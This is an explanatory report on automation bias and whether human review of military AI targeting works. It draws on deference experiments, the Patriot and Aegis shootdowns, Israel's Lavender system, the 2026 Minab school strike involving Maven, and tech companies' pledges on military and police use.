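Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the aircraft was enough to answer correctly, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as having "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing,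 while the description made little difference to civilians.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to rely on human review. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains it, but they can't prove that. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but not for other differences between the civilians and people who choose and get into West Point. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets are not yet officers, so Kahn and colleagues want others to repeat the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers.

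They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, which would mean that training does not reduce algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the number of cases roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If all those rounds were counted, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it may count as having rejected good advice.

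### Decisions to kill

In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture, but Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) removed that option in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their volunteers flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried.

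Volunteers saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and a robot told them that it could be wrong. After they gave their first answer, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
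| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Because the volunteers were usually right the first time and the robot objected at random, most of its objections were wrong. In the second experiment, the final answers of people who heard an objection were less accurate than a coin flip.

Still, they weren't foolish to defer. They could not look at the symbols again, nobody told them how they or the robot were scoring, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The experiments measure what people do when they have only a shaky memory to check a machine's answer against. The supervisor of the ten drones would be in a similar position if her screen showed a label and a blurred image for six seconds.

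When the machine disagreed with them, volunteers in both experiments changed their answers less often if they had first said "civilian" than if they had said "enemy". Reluctance to kill therefore partly limited their deference to the machine, at least in a simulation. The way the machine presented itself mattered much less. People changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that talked, and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. The talking robot used stock phrases, so this result is weak evidence about how people would respond to a language model that can argue its case.

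### How a label changes what counts as a match

Face matching is a fairer test of how well people check a machine's answers, because both photographs stay in view. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to compare 12 difficult pairs of faces in a paper booklet, with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label for each pair, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

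| | No label | Label "same" | Label "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches that volunteers recognized | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Pairs of strangers that volunteers took for one person | 19% | 25% | 17% |

The researchers wanted to know whether the labels distracted people from the faces or changed their standard for a match. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use for judgments under uncertainty, separates the two. If H is the share of true matches that people recognize and F the share of strangers they wrongly match, then

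- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion measures how much resemblance they demand before they call two faces the same.

Volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with either label. Their sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same" and 1.38 with the label "different", a gap within the margin of error. But they accepted a weaker resemblance when someone had already declared a match, with a criterion of 0.05 for "same" and 0.27 for "different". Telling reviewers to look harder would therefore not solve the problem.

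The effect was moderate, and volunteers still rejected three quarters of the false "same" labels, close to the alert reviewer's 80% in the invented example. Real software's mistakes would be harder to catch. Howard and colleagues point out that the same facial features may mislead both people and algorithms, as they did in the wrongful arrests of lookalikes, whereas the experiment assigned its false labels regardless of how alike the faces looked.

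Eighteen percent of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and 8% distrusted a computer's, but labels from either source swayed them equally. So people's stated trust in a machine is a poor guide to how much it influences them. This is a reason to be cautious about *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, in which one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

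### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Army's Patriot missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

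During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the human side. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, first worked on the system in the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense, and they did.

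Commanders then added a human check. They put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone had taken a second look and returned it to ready. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit the F-18 instead.

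An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it concluded there had been enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the Army then cut its crews' training and experience.

The Patriot already had to operate under "positive human control", but according to Hawley, nobody ever clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

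### The Navy's opposite approach

The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on ships and has similar modes, but the Navy trained its crews to use it very differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several trained sailors identify each contact, which they can do by hand even in an autonomous mode |
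| Training | Rote drills; operators learned to react fast and trust the system | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty |
| Best-known disaster | Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003 | Iran Air Flight 655 shot down in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |
| Main human error | Crews believed a wrong classification | The crew overlooked correct information |

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when an airliner took off. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending toward them, and the ship fired.

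The comparison shows that an organization can push its people toward either error with nearly the same machine. It can't show which service makes fewer mistakes, because a few accidents in different wars are not enough to calculate a rate. Neither of two popular remedies, adding more people and teaching them to be skeptical of the equipment, saved the airliner. Having a human in the loop didn't always save the allied aircraft either. According to the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, a Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and an operator confirmed the shot at a misidentified target.

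### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on algorithms in courts, welfare offices, police forces and other agencies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone approve each decision. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining what that is.

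His argument begins with evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. For example, London police officers judged live face recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that scores defendants' risk, but they typically make the decisions worse by jailing people it recommended for release and treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

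If reviewers can't correct the software, most of its errors stand, yet the rule requiring their review has made the software easier to adopt. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them. A safeguard that doesn't work thus makes a flawed tool acceptable, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say. The reprimand that the Army board proposed after the F-18 shooting fits this pattern.

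*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, makes a similar argument about weapons. It calls a person who only approves a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure", because people's attention wanders when they have nothing to do most of the time, and their skills decay without use.

Green does not want to leave decisions to machines. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval. In one case from his survey that might meet these requirements, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect.

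### Do training, time, explanations and independent evidence help?

The natural reply to Green is that much of his evidence comes from badly designed review processes. Kahn and colleagues called automation bias "a tractable issue" in their 2024 study, and there are four obvious ways to improve a reviewer's chances of catching a mistake.

The West Point result suggests that training helps, although there are doubts about what caused it. In the nine-country survey, however, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a half-day course might make officers more trusting. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications and drilled them on incidents like the two shootings, but Hawley writes that training times did not increase much. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for someone who supervises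 a nearly autonomous weapon.

Giving reviewers more time helps, but only somewhat. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that reviewers rely on the software more when they are hurried. But the labels still swayed the volunteers in Maryland, who had as much time as they wanted. The volunteers with the robot could also study the unmarked photograph for as long as they liked. More time is useful only if the reviewer has something to check.

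Explaining a machine's output doesn't always help people catch its mistakes. The West Point paper reports that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users verify the output themselves work better.

The remaining option, independent evidence, has the strongest case. A common suggestion is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. Yet their own volunteers answered first, and most of them still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Answering first offers little protection if reviewers have only glimpsed the evidence.

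People did much better when they could test the machine's claim. The cadets had the aircraft and a guide to its features in front of them, and followed wrong advice about 8% of the time. The volunteers with the robot had no such evidence, and deferred to the robot in 58% to 67% of disagreements. The difference is smaller than it looks, because some of the wrong advice given to cadets only confirmed a wrong first answer, and cadets are not typical volunteers. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, that face-matching software had more influence when masks hid part of the face.

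Organizations can also keep the reviewer's judgment separate from the machine's. Howard and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a trained examiner compares two faces without seeing the algorithm's result, and someone else combines the two results. This arrangement has improved accuracy in tests. In targeting, an analyst would assess a building from intelligence that the software had not used, without knowing that the software had labelled it a weapons store. This would take far longer than approving a list of targets.

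The reply to Green is partly right, because review can work. But the conditions it needs take a lot of resources to provide, and a rule that only requires "human oversight" doesn't guarantee any of them.

### From volunteers to real operations

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers, and no lives depended on their answers. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble how soldiers identify targets. Professionals may do better because they know the equipment and the place, or worse because they are tired, frightened and under orders to hurry.

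Laboratory experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. In the aircraft and face experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. Real software may be wrong in only one in ten or one in a hundred recommendations, and people become less careful when a machine is consistently accurate. But software can also help reviewers avoid rare errors of their own. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the software helped people notice the occasional pair of different faces among many true matches, although it could also bias them.

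Armies publish little data that would show how well their officers catch a machine's mistakes. The reported review times from Gaza and Iran show how long officers looked, but not how many errors they caught. An army could measure this by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to training exercises and counting how many its officers approve. Airport security agencies already run a similar test by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

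## What did human review amount to in Gaza and Iran?

Israeli and American officials have said that people decided what to bomb in Gaza and Iran, and that AI only helped them. Neither military has published figures on how often its reviewers rejected a target. Outsiders know about those reviews only through journalists, whose sources were mostly anonymous.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used at least two AI systems to propose targets in the war that began with Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023. One of them, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposes buildings. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said it had produced 100 targets a day, while analysts used to find 50 a year in Gaza.

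Lavender proposes people as targets. The public learned of it in April 2024 from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.

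Lavender reportedly compared almost everyone in Gaza with known militants, using signs such as frequent changes of phone or address, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Someone then had to choose the minimum score that made a person a target. A lower minimum adds more people to the list on weaker evidence, so this choice affected thousands of people and probably mattered more than the check on any single name.

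The army wanted long lists of targets. In 2021 the head of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name in which he complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software can find targets faster, but if people don't also approve them faster, the unapproved names pile up.

### Twenty seconds a name

Abraham's sources said the army got through the pile by approving targets faster. In the first weeks of the war, it gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. One officer, quoted by Longreads (2024), said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams reports that an officer identified as B., possibly the same person, told Abraham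 that verification took "just a few seconds".

The check made some sense because the armed wings reportedly have no female members, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But it would not have caught a man Lavender had misidentified. Abraham's examples include police and rescue workers whose calls resembled a militant's, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant once owned.

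According to Abraham, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved the system for wide use. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had a loose connection to militants or none. The rate may have varied, since any change in the cut-off score would have changed it. The army also did not bomb everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of mistaken killings.

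At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a proper check takes an hour per name, a hundred officers would need more than nine working weeks.

### The army's account

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition of a military target. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, the military's position was that the computer's output was only advisory and humans still made the key decisions.

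Both accounts may be true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing their work. But the officers said that commanders had excused them from checking, which the rules as described would not allow.

The military has confirmed that its analysts use AI tools, and it has written about the Gospel on its website. But the 37,000 names, the 20-second reviews, the 10% error rate and the sweeping permission all come from Abraham's unnamed sources. These sources are more credible because they had direct experience and were admitting to conduct that reflects badly on themselves. Still, six people's accounts can't show what was normal across an army, and the 20-second figure may describe only one man's habit.

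In December 2024, a New York Times investigation found that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that it obeyed the law. The finding supports Abraham's account of looser standards, but it doesn't establish how long officers spent checking each name. No official inquiry appears to have published how many of Lavender's names officers checked or rejected, or how many of the people named were bombed.

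The Israeli military wrote in November 2023 that its goal for the Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. A high rate of agreement would prove little, though, unless the analyst had worked from separate evidence instead of seeing the machine's answer first and spending 20 seconds on it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and had struck 13,000 within a month. The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

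According to Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined radar signals, intercepted communications, and satellite and drone images into one view of the battlefield. He said it then identified which unit was best placed to hit each target and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. Officers can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

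A single team that reviewed 1,000 targets one after another over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. No army works like that, and other assumptions give very different results.

| Invented arrangement | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| One team, during the 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 teams at once, during the 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 teams, eight hours a day for the 30 days before the war | 4.8 hours |

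The count of 1,000 targets doesn't show whether anyone hurried or took care. Armies prepare many targets long before a war, and one of the sites struck on the first day had been in American databases for years. But a target can stay in a database that long without anyone looking at it.

The targets that came later in the month are more worrying because commanders probably had less time to prepare them in advance. The campaign averaged about 430 targets a day, which would give a single team 200 seconds for each. The best evidence of haste comes from people who saw the work. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that once took hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had "exceedingly small" windows to review the intelligence, though he gave no figure.

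### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The provincial governor said the attack happened at around 10:45, while survivors said it was after 11:15. The school had announced that it was closing, so families had begun to collect their children, but most parents had half an hour or less to get there.

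Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. In its legal analysis, Just Security describes a likely third strike nearby and adds that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

Published death tolls still differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died, and Iranian state media gave 168. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official count to 156. Airwars (2026), a British group that investigates civilian casualties, has since matched names to at least 157 people.

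| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Iranian state media, early reports | 168 | Not separated |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, all named | 123 |

The lower figures are more reliable because investigators had time to identify the bodies, some only by DNA. Airwars looks for independent evidence of each name on a government's list. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils from Shajareh Tayyebeh, which news reports often call a girls' school. The boys' classrooms were on the ground floor and the girls' were above.

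### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on the same block as Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy buildings that American commanders wanted to hit, and its site had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) showed that a fence had separated the two by 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The source is a partisan newsletter and its headline is stronger than its text, but it summarizes in detail Bloomberg's September investigation, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

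The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labeled the compound as military. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against imagery or data from a sister agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story from March carried by the Oman Observer. People briefed on the inquiry could not yet say who had failed to do this. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency before the war, so officers may have had little reason to revisit the entry.

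One analyst did notice the changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main target database. O'Connor lists "ignored warnings" among the reported causes of the strike. If that refers to the analyst's note, "ignored" is probably unfair to the people who planned the strike, because The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody ever saw the note.

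The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. During the Biden administration, it had set up teams to reduce civilian casualties. They helped commanders draw up "no strike" lists of schools and religious sites, checked that targets were military, and suggested smaller weapons where civilians lived nearby. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. According to Erfan's summary, the team at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

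Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", a criticism that applies whether or not AI was used.

### What AI had to do with it

Nobody has shown that AI picked out the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* explains that the building was already in the database with the wrong label, and that Maven adopted the label. People had supplied that label, so Maven did not have to recognize the building, and its well-known weakness at recognizing objects is not relevant here. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

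The investigators' narrower complaint about AI is that some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which is a subtle form of automation bias. Maven raised no flag about Minab.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well be correct about what Maven did at the time. But if Palantir did not think Maven was supposed to find stale intelligence, the staff who relied on it to do so had badly misunderstood the software. Either Palantir or the Pentagon should have made sure they knew Maven was not meant for this.

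Sources in Semafor's report blame people rather than AI, but software can make human mistakes more likely, as when an officer skips a check because the software seems to cover it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but carried it into decisions very quickly, leaving fewer chances to verify it. That is plausible, though hard to prove from one case. Old data also led American forces to hit wrong targets long before Maven. In 1999, they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong and databases failed to show the embassy's current address.

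Reports conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times story in the Oman Observer says that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. Heise online found no sign that a chatbot played a decisive role in choosing the school. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. Both statements could be true even if something Claude wrote had helped persuade the officer.

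### The unreleased inquiry

By March, a preliminary American inquiry had concluded that US forces were probably responsible for the school strike. The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. By June, according to Airwars, it had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the nearby base.

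President Trump said on March 7 that Iran was responsible for the school strike. Around the end of June, he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us", according to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was still open.

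The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on November 26. Until it does, the public account of what went wrong depends on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame onto the software or away from it. The physical evidence is much stronger because anyone can look at the satellite pictures of the fence and the playground.

### What the person approving would have needed

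Witnesses told a congressional hearing on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether approval can stop a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. Abraham's sources also described strikes on houses the target had already left, and catching that error takes a different check from catching a mistaken name.

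| Mistake | What would have exposed it | Could the person approving have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender lists a rescue worker as a militant | The calls behind the score, and a source other than phone data | Not in 20 seconds, and the army reportedly did not require it |
| A militant has left the house before the bomb falls | Confirmation just before the strike that he is still there | Only if somebody was watching the house |
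| The target database labels a school as a naval base | The date of the last check, and a new satellite picture beside an old one | Within minutes if the screen showed them; otherwise only by asking for them |
| An analyst's warning sits in a separate system | A connection between the systems | No, however long the review |

More time for review would have helped most with Lavender. The army held the intelligence behind each name, and an officer who was given an hour and told to read it could have spotted a shared nickname or a secondhand phone.

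An officer reviewing the Minab target could have studied the database entry for hours and still approved the strike in good faith. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. The detectives who arrested Kimberlee Williams had the same problem when they compared two photographs that the software had already paired.

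The missing check would also have taken little time. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets had entries more than two years old, and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare two satellite pictures and search a map for schools and hospitals, 20 analysts could have checked them all in two and a half hours. These numbers are invented, and some sites would need much longer. But the Pentagon chose when the war began, so it could have done this work before the first strike.

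After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies "that human review missed", in the company's words. The function could catch another mislabeled school, but it can't flag a note in a database it doesn't read, and it could give staff more reason to assume that a target without a flag is safe to strike.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards. According to Torpey, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab. They therefore knew on the first day that at least one old entry in the target database was badly wrong. American and Israeli forces struck about 12,000 more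 targets over the following month, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether anyone checked the other old entries first.

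## Have pledges changed what is deployed?

Google stopped working on Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, but American officers still used Maven to plan strikes on Iran eight years later. Some other pledges have had more effect.

A pledge constrains a company or government if it causes them to refuse a use, redesign a system, end a contract or delay a deployment. Causation is hard to prove, since companies also drop projects because they are unprofitable or embarrassing. A company can also keep its pledge without changing what an army or police force deploys, if a competitor takes over the work.

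### Google's promise and its removal

Pressure from employees led Google to announce in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract, and to publish its AI principles about a week later. The written pledge came after the announcement, so it can't have caused the exit.

The principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Their first big test came that October, when Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* attributes this to another employee protest. Google itself said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Microsoft won the contract, but the Pentagon canceled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon.

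In December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion replacement, according to The Next Web. Its principles had not changed. The two decisions may have been consistent, because the Pentagon had split the new contract among four companies, which made it easier for each to take only the work it wanted. But the pledge had not kept Google out of military computing.

Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". In the new version, it promises "appropriate human oversight" instead. The Pentagon launched its AI platform GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's workforce of three million, and in April it extended Gemini to classified networks.

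Google might have been able to do all this under the old text, which covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. That is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. Google deleted the old wording even though it may have been easy to work around. Perhaps employees could still quote it in arguments, or it made military customers doubt that Google would keep working with them.

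Employees have less influence now than in 2018, when the protest letter had about 4,000 signatures. In April 2026, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter against classified work, and Google confirmed the deal a day later. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that after 2018 Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two researchers have since left Google DeepMind, and that others have left or are preparing to.

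### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on face recognition. The terms of the three promises differed, though news reports often grouped them together.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering "general purpose" face recognition, and to oppose its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling | In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million for a British Home Office biometrics system that includes face matching |
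| Amazon | To bar police from using the face recognition in its Rekognition software for one year | Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 and does not appear to have lifted it |
| Microsoft | Not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law regulates it | Congress does not appear to have passed such a law; in 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service |

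IBM said the British contract was consistent with its promise, presumably because a system built for one customer is not "general purpose". Amazon's ban also has limits. In early 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons and nudity. It was unclear from the listing whether the project would also match faces.

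Amazon gave up existing customers, including a sheriff's office in Oregon that had used Rekognition to search its mugshots. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to American police departments at the time, so its promise ruled out future sales without ending any contracts.

The three promises did little to stop police from using facial recognition, because specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI were already selling it to them. The wrongful arrests of Porcha Woodruff in 2023 and Trevis Williams in 2025 came years after the promises. Detroit's later restriction on arrest warrants probably protects people there more than all three promises, because it applies no matter who makes the software.

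### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's action against Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, is the clearest example of a company stopping a use already under way. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza.

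Microsoft ordered a new review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft could cite its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

But Microsoft had not discovered the breach itself. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data, and he credited the Guardian with information the company could not get. Microsoft could enforce its rule because somebody leaked, and without the leak Unit 8200 would probably still be a customer in good standing.

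The effect on surveillance may have been small. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and, according to its sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed where the recordings went, but the unit could have copied them in those few days.

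### The drone-swarm contest

On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that lets one person direct a group of drones. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, says the aim is to turn a commander's intent, given by "voice, text, and haptic input", into "machine execution".

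Google entered a Pentagon drone swarm contest, and its proposal advanced. On February 11, it told the government it was dropping out. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by reporters show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). A Google spokesperson later gave another reason, that the company wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective".

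If the ethics review decided the matter, it led Google to refuse a weapons project a year after the company deleted its public promise not to build weapons. That would show that an internal process can outlast the pledge it was set up to serve. Outsiders still can't rely on such a process, because they don't know its rules and Google can overrule it.

The contest went on without Google. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI were among those chosen to compete, according to UAS Vision's reprint of the full story, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. The contest's later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which is much closer to weapons work than steering drones by voice.

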